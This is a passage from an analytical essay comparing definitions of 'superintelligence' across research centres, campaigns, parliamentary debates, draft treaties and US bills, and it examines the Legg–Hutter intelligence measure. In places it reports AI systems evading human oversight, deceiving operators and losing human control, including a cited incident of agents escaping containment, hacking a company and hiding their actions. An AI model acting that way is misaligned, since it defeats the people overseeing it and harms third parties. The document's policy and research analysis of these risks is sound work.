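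CSER then writes that this development could bring an economic, social and political transition as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. This is a claim about AI's effects, which do not follow automatically from its abilities. A system could outperform people in many domains and still change little if it were very expensive to run, or if the law kept it out of most jobs. CSER allows for this by writing "could". Its next heading refers to "transformative AI", a term that also describes AI by its effects.

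The page divides the dangers into accidents and misuse. CSER worries about accidents because current systems often go wrong in unpredictable ways, aligning their behaviour with human goals has proved difficult, and accidents with more powerful systems would be far more destructive. On misuse, it says that advanced AI could be a major economic and military asset, which bad actors might use to do harm, and that competition to develop it first might turn into an arms race.

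In both cases, the harm grows with the power of the system. CSER does not describe a threshold at which the danger begins, such as the point where a system becomes superior in most domains. The page also does not describe people in the position of Price's gorillas, losing out because an AI has taken control of their environment. Its account of the risk is more cautious than the one Price gave in 2012.

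"Superintelligence" appears only once on the page, where CSER writes that the community "working towards safe and beneficial superintelligence" has grown worldwide. CSER says it works closely with this community, which grew partly through a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that the centre helped to organise. The conference led to an open letter in favour of research into safe and beneficial AI. CSER therefore uses the word for an aim it shares with others, and does not explain on the page what would count as achieving it. Nearby paragraphs use "advanced AI", "more powerful systems" and "transformative AI" in much the same way, so CSER may have treated the terms as roughly interchangeable.

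A reader could reasonably conclude that by "superintelligence" CSER means AI that is superior to humans in many domains. But the text doesn't support the stronger claim that CSER defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across most domains. The description of AI as superior to humans is a forecast rather than a definition, appears in a different paragraph from the word "superintelligence", and refers to "many" domains, not "most". A system that beat people at four of the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues list would arguably be superior in many domains, but not in most.

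The phrase "outperforms humans across most domains" is a fairly loose paraphrase of CSER's position. The centre's account of its own history lists AI as one of several research areas, but it doesn't use the word "superintelligence" or contain a definition that would support the phrase. CSER updated that account in 2023 or later, since it mentions the centre's parent institute, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023. The summary of CSER's work in the institute's *Our Research* refers generally to "extreme risks associated with emerging technologies".

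CSER's research on AI was more specific than its introductory page. The page lists "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks" as a current project. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded it through its AI safety grants. The plural "paradigms" suggests that there could be several kinds of AGI with different risks. If so, knowing that a system outperforms humans across many domains would not be enough to tell how dangerous it was. The page also lists several papers on how to measure generality, some by researchers at the centre.

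### What CSER told Parliament

Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)* on behalf of CSER to a House of Lords committee that in 2021 was studying how the UK prepares for extreme risks. The submission therefore represents the centre more directly than a paper by individual researchers would. The body of the text does not mention superintelligence or AGI.

Avin and colleagues cite works that define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 10% of the human population or, on lower thresholds, more than ten million people. They take their definition of existential risk from Bostrom.

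They recommend breaking any extreme risk into three parts: the critical system a threat damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the human body, spreads through transport networks and becomes a catastrophe because nobody contains it in time.

A machine's level of intelligence has no obvious place in this scheme. To apply the scheme to superintelligence, someone would have to work out which critical systems the machine could damage, how the damage would spread and why people would fail to stop it. None of this follows from a definition that only compares the machine with humans, although a machine better than people at planning and persuasion would presumably be harder to stop.

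Avin and colleagues call it "dangerously simplistic" to focus on individual hazards, such as new technologies. They want the government to consider each technology's social and political setting, including whether competition makes people more likely to deploy something unsafe. They usually discuss AI in connection with a specific use. For instance, they recommend international agreements on military AI, especially where it affects nuclear forces.

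Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave, the executive director of CFI, gave oral evidence to the same committee on 13 January 2021. Nobody in the session mentioned superintelligence or AGI, according to the transcript (Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Rees, a committee member, asked the witnesses to look "somewhat ahead in AI", but his question was about an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders. Beard replied that AI was increasingly able to exploit the human weak point in computer security by deceiving people. He also compared the state of knowledge about AI to that of quantum mechanics in 1930, when scientists had good ideas but much remained unknown.

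This silence is only weak evidence about what CSER's researchers believed. The committee was asking about national risk planning, and Beard complained that the UK's official risk assessment considered only the immediate future. Witnesses who wanted to influence that planning had good reason to discuss problems that ministers would recognise.

The University of Cambridge's case study gives a similar impression of the centre's priorities. Its main example of CSER's work on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on security threats from AI that CSER researchers wrote with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others. The university credits the report with persuading OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in 2019. But the case study was meant to show that research had changed what people do, so the university would naturally have chosen work with visible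 effects over work on machines that did not exist yet.

AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CSER and CFI, is concerned with the long term and describes its subject by AI's effects. Its first question, how developments in AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society", covers superintelligence without requiring a definition of it.

### A strict definition in the 2023 chapter

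Burden and colleagues' history is a chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), which Beard, Rees and colleagues edited as an introduction to the study of existential risk. Beard and Rees were leading figures at CSER, but the chapter gives the opinions of Burden and colleagues, not an official position of the centre.

In the chapter, Burden and colleagues use Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". This standard is far higher than "many domains", and it specifies that the comparison is with the best human brains. They point out that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone might build such an intellect. They leave out his list of required abilities, which included social skills.

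Burden and colleagues also use "superintelligence" in other senses. They say a superintelligence can by definition outsmart "humanity at every turn", which is a higher standard than beating the best individual brains. In a scenario near the end of the chapter, a single system rapidly becomes "superintelligent on all human tasks". Here "superintelligent" describes how well a system performs a task, and "all" adds the breadth that Bostrom's definition already includes.

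They describe language models as the first systems to come close to being truly general-purpose, and also as inconsistent in their reasoning and not very useful for practical tasks. Their judgement about usefulness is now badly out of date, but the description shows that they already distinguished breadth from competence, as Toner later argued about the original ChatGPT.

### Why the chapter's authors call the concept vague

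In their account of recent developments, Burden and colleagues call superintelligence, AGI and human-level machine intelligence "vague concepts", and write that some existential risks from AI do not depend on them. They say that researchers have therefore shifted towards transformative AI. They don't explain which part of Bostrom's definition is vague, but "practically every field" is an obvious candidate, because he neither lists the fields nor says how to count them.

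The point about risks that don't depend on these concepts is probably more important than their vagueness. Researchers could make a vague definition more precise by agreeing on a list of domains and a human baseline. But if AI could cause a catastrophe without being generally superior to humans, even a precise definition of superintelligence would leave out part of the danger. Examples from Burden and colleagues include deliberate misuse, cyberweapons and other AI-driven technologies that make nuclear war more likely, and a decline in society's ability to reason about its problems. They also cite a survey in which specialists in AI safety and governance disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely.

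Burden and colleagues still see breadth as relevant. They consider Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI might consist of many limited services, but think a single general agent would probably be more competitive once somebody could build one.

They also continue to use the word "superintelligent" after calling the concept vague, most notably when they discuss oversight. Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their behaviour, and this stops working when people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad. The concept of transformative AI helps little here, because how much a technology affects society is a separate question from whether anyone can check its work.

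For oversight, the comparison that matters is between an AI system and the people checking it, on the task they are checking. Bostrom's "practically every field" isn't quite the right standard, because a person checking a system's mathematics will struggle when the system becomes much better at mathematics, even if it is bad at everything else. Iterated amplification, a method that Burden and colleagues describe, takes account of the checker's ability. It divides a difficult task into parts until each is simple enough for a person to judge, and then combines the results.

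The definition of transformative AI doesn't mention a level of intelligence, but researchers still compare AI with humans when they try to predict its arrival. Burden and colleagues report one forecast, now several years old, that gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. It estimated when training a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do would become cheap enough for someone to attempt.

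### Near-term harms and human extinction

CSER's AI page lists *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. As its title indicates, the paper is about connecting two debates that are often held separately, one about the harms of existing systems and the other about the risks of much more advanced ones. Avin and colleagues made a similar recommendation to the Lords, calling for productive debate and policies on "both existing and future AI policy issues".

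Cave told the Lords that AI is a general technology, more like steam or electricity than a single distinct risk. He said a committee studying the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding engines or hands caught in the gears, and missed the industrialisation of warfare, the rapid growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism.

CSER's page also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, but only AI that has become superior to humans in many domains. Cave applied the comparison to the AI of 2021, without that condition. If he was right, AI could change society profoundly long before it outperforms people across most domains, and there may be no clear boundary between near-term and long-term concerns.

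The steam engine analogy is less useful for some of the risks that interested CSER's founders, because a steam engine cannot make plans or resist being turned off. Cave's argument therefore works best for AI's indirect effects on work, politics and war. It does not rule out a separate danger from machines that can outwit the people in charge of them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh discusses that danger in a later review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). By then he had moved from his role as executive director of CSER to a post at CFI. The review describes three ways in which AI might contribute to a global catastrophe. People could use it to wage more destructive wars, it could advance dangerous science faster than people can understand and govern the results, or humans could lose control of an AGI. He links loss of control most directly to extinction.

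The AGI in this scenario is autonomous and has "superhuman cognitive and strategic planning ability". Many authors would call such a system superintelligent, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's use of "AGI" is closer to that of the 2012 university article than to most definitions that separate AGI from superintelligence. He also gives more detail than CSER's page about which abilities matter. He singles out strategic planning, rather than the number of domains in which the system outperforms humans, and combines it with autonomy because his example is a system that gets around human oversight as an obstacle. The system might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale and cause human extinction because it was indifferent to whether people survived.

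He reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published research on AI. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of those who answered put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or more. He adds that the subject remains controversial and that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely. The survey shows that concern is common among AI researchers. But because the result is about "advanced AI", it does not show how capable a system they had in mind, or in how many domains that system would have to outperform humans.

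## How do other research centres, campaigners and lawmakers word it?

Most other organisations set a higher standard than CSER's "many domains". They write "all", "nearly all" or "most", and some add that the machine must be far better than humans. The choice often makes little difference in a research paper, but it matters much more in a proposed ban on superintelligence, because an official or a court would have to decide whether a particular system meets the definition.

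### Research centres

The best-known wording from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is "virtually all domains of interest", from the 2014 book Bostrom wrote there. He founded the institute in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of more advanced AI, uses a stricter standard. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. "Capacities" is an odd word here, because a country's military capacity depends on its ships and factories as well as its generals. MIRI probably means skill, but taken literally, the definition excludes a machine that can plan better than every general if it has no army.

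MIRI can use such a strict definition because it expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. Its main example is Go, where within about a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips. If AI moves that fast, a system will be better than people at "most" things only briefly before it is better at all of them, so the choice between "most" and "all" hardly matters. But MIRI also expects weaker systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. The longer that phase lasts, the more systems will count as superintelligent under one definition but not another.

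Forethought, a research non-profit, relies little on the definition of superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write of "AI far smarter than humans", which specifies a large margin but not the range of domains. Their argument depends more specifically on AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour", which they think could compress decades of technological progress into years or months. An AI might do this while remaining worse than people at persuasion or law. If enough copies worked at once, it perhaps wouldn't need to outperform the best scientists either.

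MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on aligning a superintelligence with human values. They also worry about new weapons, a small group using AI to seize power, and the rights of digital beings. Some of these problems would arrive before there was a superintelligence to help solve them, so when a system first meets a definition of superintelligence is not especially important for their purposes.

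The wording closest to Bostrom's is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security paper by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company. It defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Its summary also describes AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain". That phrase omits "vastly", so it would cover a system only slightly ahead of people, which the definition would exclude.

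The difference could matter for what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. They argue that rival states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a government must judge what a project is likely to produce. If two governments set this threshold differently, one might attack a project that the other considered ordinary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the danger. They want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, and they list setting these thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

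The campaign group ControlAI defines superintelligence by power instead of performance. Its web page *Superintelligent AI* describes it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". More than 125 UK lawmakers support the group's campaign. The definition sets a very high standard, since "any nation" includes the United States. Whether a system meets it also depends on circumstances, because the same program might be powerful if people connected it to banks and weapons, but powerless on an isolated computer. The definition makes clear why someone should worry, but it would be hard to use as a test, since a government could probably confirm that an AI was more powerful than the state only when it was too late to do much about it.

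### Two versions of the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. It proposes "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, about 5,000 of them from another group's petition.

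The sentence does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes the goal of leading AI companies as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". (The institute's website dates the release to March 2026, months after the launch it announces.) The press release's definition covers fewer tasks and does not require AI to outperform humans significantly.

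The table applies both wordings to five systems, taking "most" to mean more than half. The second row is the hypothetical system from the comparison of rival definitions. It beats everyone by a wide margin in seven of nine cognitive domains but is only somewhat better than average at learning new skills.

| System | Context paragraph: "significantly", "essentially all" | Press release: "most", any margin |
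|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Not covered | Not covered |
| The invented system | Not covered | Covered |
| Slightly better than the best human at every cognitive task | Not covered | Covered |
| Better than 99% of people at every cognitive task, but never the best | Not covered | Not covered |
| Far better than everyone at every cognitive task, but only answers questions | Covered | Covered |

A ban based on the press release would therefore be considerably broader. It would cover systems with serious weaknesses and systems that had only just overtaken people. Developers would probably build both kinds before any system that met the stricter wording, so the choice between "most" and "essentially all" partly determines how early they would have to stop.

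Neither version covers the fourth system. At least one person is still better at each task, so it doesn't outperform "all humans" at anything. Yet a company could run a million copies of it, and Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level in every domain would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

"All humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean each person separately or everyone working together, which is Ngo's much higher standard.

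A bigger difficulty is that the Statement asks for a ban on development, which has to take effect before the system exists. Developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A company could therefore break either version of the ban by accident, and an inspector could not use either version to decide which training runs to stop.

The signatories don't all understand the proposal in the same way. Hardin quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could meet the Statement's first condition, and the ban would be permanent. Stuart Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence,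 they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. His complaint is about products and business models, and a system could do all of those things without outperforming anyone at most cognitive tasks.

### The House of Lords in January 2026

British lawmakers discussed the subject several times in January 2026. The question for a short debate on 8 January quoted the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". His phrase describes how a system behaves and does not compare its ability with that of humans. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate is also mostly about loss of control. It mentions superintelligence only briefly, as a hypothetical AI that could "outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks".

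Those who talk about control instead of superiority still need to define their terms. The House of Lords Library reports that RAND, a US research organisation commissioned by the government to study the problem, recommended that governments and developers first agree on what "loss of control" means.

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". She said the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, helps identify emerging risks, including paths towards "any kind of superintelligence". She also said that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use. Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange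 from the official record.

Regulators can oversee how AI is used without defining superintelligence. A medical regulator, for example, can check whether a diagnostic tool is safe without comparing its abilities with a human's in other fields. But this doesn't answer Lord Hunt's question, which was about development. He pointed out that companies were trying to build superintelligence without knowing what would happen, and that nothing currently stopped them. A regulator that acts only once a system is in use might be too late if the danger arises during testing.

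Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said in a debate on 29 January that Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI had the best definition of superintelligence, a system that outperforms all human beings (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*). He praised the paper for separating narrow from general AI, and described AlphaFold as "narrow ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That label is his own, since Morris and colleagues, who wrote the paper, use "superintelligence" only for general systems.

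Under Tarassenko's usage, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit AlphaFold unless it included the word "general". He seems to have been aware of this, because when he supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission, he described its subject as the ethics of "general ASI". He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

Tarassenko placed general AI at level 1, "emerging", where Morris and colleagues had put the chatbots of 2023. The rating was probably out of date by the time he spoke. He expected the next generation of models to reach AGI. He wanted the government to consult on regulating it and to consider giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test companies' models. Those tests still depended on voluntary agreements.

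### A treaty that counts operations and chips

MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They present it as a practical version of the prohibition that the Statement's signatories asked for. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they don't use this definition to decide what is illegal.

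The rules in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement depend mainly on computing power. Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, which developers can count or estimate. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence or make violations easier to hide.

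These limits would rule out systems far less capable than those the definition describes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and the treaty would forbid training a model of that size again. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that such automation would quickly lead to superintelligence.

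They admit that a fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If training became six times as efficient every year, for example, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 216 times as many operations today, or about 2 × 10^26. The treaty therefore lets its members change the limits, and its restrictions on research are meant to slow the improvement in algorithms. Those restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because algorithms, unlike chips, take up no physical space.

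### Definitions in US bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, contains an unusually detailed definition. An artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
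- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly let it escape human control.

The second condition only requires a system to "match" humans, which is a much lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence set, and many authors would call such a system AGI. The bill also doesn't specify which humans the system has to match. The other two conditions narrow the definition, because they exclude a system that is far better than everyone at everything but only answers questions and can't alter itself.

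Companies' duties under the bill don't depend on the bill's definition of superintelligence. They apply to the developer of any "advanced" system, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a government testing programme and hand over information such as a model's code on request. The penalty for refusing, or for releasing a model without complying, would be at least $1 million a day. Only the testing programme would have to consider superintelligence. The programme would advise Congress on how likely tested systems were to reach it, and draw up options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation.

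Hawley and Blumenthal use a third kind of criterion for the tests, which would estimate the likelihood of harmful incidents, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by an AI to deceive its operators. Their bill therefore describes the long-term worry by capability, assigns legal duties by computing power and tests for effects. Using separate criteria seems sensible, but a developer that built a dangerous system with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. The energy secretary could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

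Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence directly. Their September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This would make it illegal to build a machine that only equalled a typical adult across a broad range of tasks. "Broad range" is looser than "most" and close to CSER's "many". Of the five systems in the table above, only AlphaFold would clearly fall outside the ban.

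Other descriptions of the bill set a higher threshold. On the day of the announcement, Sanders's office wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Three weeks later, when the lawmakers unveiled the legislation, Cappelletti's (2026) *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* also reported the standard as exceeding human cognitive ability. Under that wording, the bill would ban only what comes after AGI, whereas a standard of "matching" human ability would ban AGI as well.

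The bill would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, however well it performs at other things. This second test is based on the harm itself, so it doesn't require anyone to list domains or choose a human baseline. But no one can safely confirm that a system could overpower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

Sanders and Casar address this by proposing to ban some of those lesser abilities too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill prohibits "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Testers can look for these in existing models. Some are very broad, though. For example, deceiving humans includes bluffing by a poker program,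 which presumably nobody wants to ban.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide what they were doing. This example supports the ban on precursors better than the ban on superintelligence, because the agents were alarming for deceiving people and breaking out, not for outperforming humans across a broad range of tasks.

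Precise wording matters more in this bill than in Hawley and Blumenthal's because some violations carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A developer facing prison would ask which humans an AI has to outperform, at which tasks, and at how many tasks.

Other bills avoid the problem by regulating something else. A March 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its opening findings but would stop the construction of AI data centres. It defines these by their buildings, equipment and server racks, which an inspector can examine. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, concerns AI that becomes self-aware and develops its own ambitions. These traits are separate from ability and much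 harder to test for.

### The bills pending in December 2026

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, although one was still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

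The third, the SAFE AI Act, is the only one with sponsors from both parties, who announced it in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. A government centre could also require a company to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and maintain a certain level of human oversight.

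None of these powers depends on a system being superintelligent. The SAFE AI Act combines all three kinds of criterion. Safety tests and limits on growth deal with capability, limits on inputs could cover computing power, and developers would be liable for the effects of unintended actions their models take against other people. Congress would leave much of the detail to officials, who could change a standard without a new law.

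This moves the problem of definition rather than solving it, because officials would need a way to measure capabilities in order to limit how fast they grow. OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A poor definition in a statute may last for decades, but officials can revise a poor measure after a year. The main drawback is delay. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

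### When "super intelligence" means all AI

The US government has since given the word another meaning. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". On 29 September he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government now prefers the new term in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

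Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the term already had a technical meaning. In official American usage it now applies to ordinary AI, which would include a spam filter, and no longer implies a comparison with people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

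This may have little practical effect on a bill with its own definition, because courts generally follow the definition in the statute. It is a bigger problem for a short public appeal like the Statement, because an American who learned the word from government documents could take "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to mean a ban on all AI.

### Is it useful to leave the term vague?

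The best argument for a vague term is that it lets people with different worries support the same demand. Hardin lists signatories who rarely appear together, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Some fear extinction, while others worry more about jobs, human dignity or national security. If the Statement had specified a list of domains and a percentile, many of them would probably have argued about the list.

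Campaigners can also reasonably say that a public appeal, unlike a statute, is meant to persuade politicians to act, and that legislators can write the definitions later with expert advice. People agreed that they wanted clean air long before anyone set a limit for each pollutant.

But vagueness causes problems even at this stage, because it makes it easy for governments to put off a decision. When Lord Hunt asked about regulation, Baroness Lloyd began by saying that people still disagreed about the definition. The problems get worse once there is a law to enforce. If nobody can tell whether a system is a superintelligence, cautious companies may abandon harmless work, while bolder ones may insist that their systems fall short in some domain. If the law said "essentially all cognitive tasks", a developer could defend itself by finding a few tasks at which people were still better, whereas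 "a broad range" would let a prosecutor go after almost any general-purpose model.

Support for a vague demand may also shrink when the demand is made precise. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't mention the definition, so this is only weak evidence that the wording was the reason.

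People who signed the Statement to prevent a machine that outperforms all humans at essentially everything did not thereby agree to the draft treaty's ban on training runs of 10^24 operations, a limit that models already on the market exceed. Scher and colleagues make a serious argument that a ban needs a limit this low, but that argument goes beyond the Statement, and the signatures don't show how many people accept it.

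Political opponents can also unite without a vague term. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have both campaigned against data centres, which are among the most concrete targets in AI policy. People can oppose a data centre because of extinction risk, electricity prices or the view from their homes, and an inspector can still check whether anyone has built it.

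## Can breadth of ability be measured?

To apply any law or treaty that refers to "most" or "nearly all" tasks, somebody has to measure how broad a system's abilities are. The Legg–Hutter score, from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to do this without a list of domains.

### The Legg–Hutter measure, term by term

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter look for a definition of machine intelligence that is formal, objective and practical enough to serve as a test. Their formula is:

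Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts and receives rewards. μ is an environment, a world with rules for how things change and when the agent earns a reward. Chess is an environment if winning earns a reward, and so is a maze with a prize at the exit. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

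V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over chance outcomes. Legg and Hutter limit this total to at most 1 so that one environment with unusually large rewards can't outweigh all the others.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

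Suppose only three environments existed, with these invented numbers:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.16. Agent B gets half of that, plus 1/1,024 for chess, for a total of about 0.08. B's perfect chess adds little to its score because chess takes a longer program than the other two environments.

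There are infinitely many environments, so the weights have to shrink somehow to keep the sum finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

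The objection seems fair. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't imply that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complicated one. A defender could reply that the weights are the odds of an agent finding itself in each environment, so Occam's razor does apply. That reply works for an agent that knows nothing about where it is, but people who want to know whether a machine is superintelligent already know it will be in this world, which is complicated.

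### Why nobody can calculate the score

The sum has infinitely many terms, and in general even a single weight can't be computed. To prove that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, a mathematician would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. A mathematician can keep finding shorter programs but usually can't know whether an even shorter one exists.

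Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A long enough calculation can get arbitrarily close to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. They still built a prototype test, which generates random programs in a very simple programming language, uses them as environments and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the test gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate K. But random programs have little in common with anything people do, so a high score wouldn't show that a system could write a contract or design a bridge.

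The formula also depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of each program. In the theory's terms, this is the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A programmer can translate between any two general-purpose languages by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so an environment's complexity never differs between them by more than a fixed amount. That difference is harmless in much of the theory, but it matters for measuring intelligence because a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

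Suppose a second language has chess built in as a short command. Chess now takes 2 bits instead of 10, and the pattern and the maze each take one bit more. A's score falls to about 0.08 and B's rises to about 0.29, so B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores close to the maximum. Many of these machines would be very contrived, and scores based on ordinary programming languages would probably differ much less. But there is no generally accepted rule for which machines count as natural. Legg and Hutter's definition is formal, but it is less objective than they hoped, because whoever picks the machine has some of the same influence over the result as whoever picks a list of domains.

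### AGI and superintelligence on one scale

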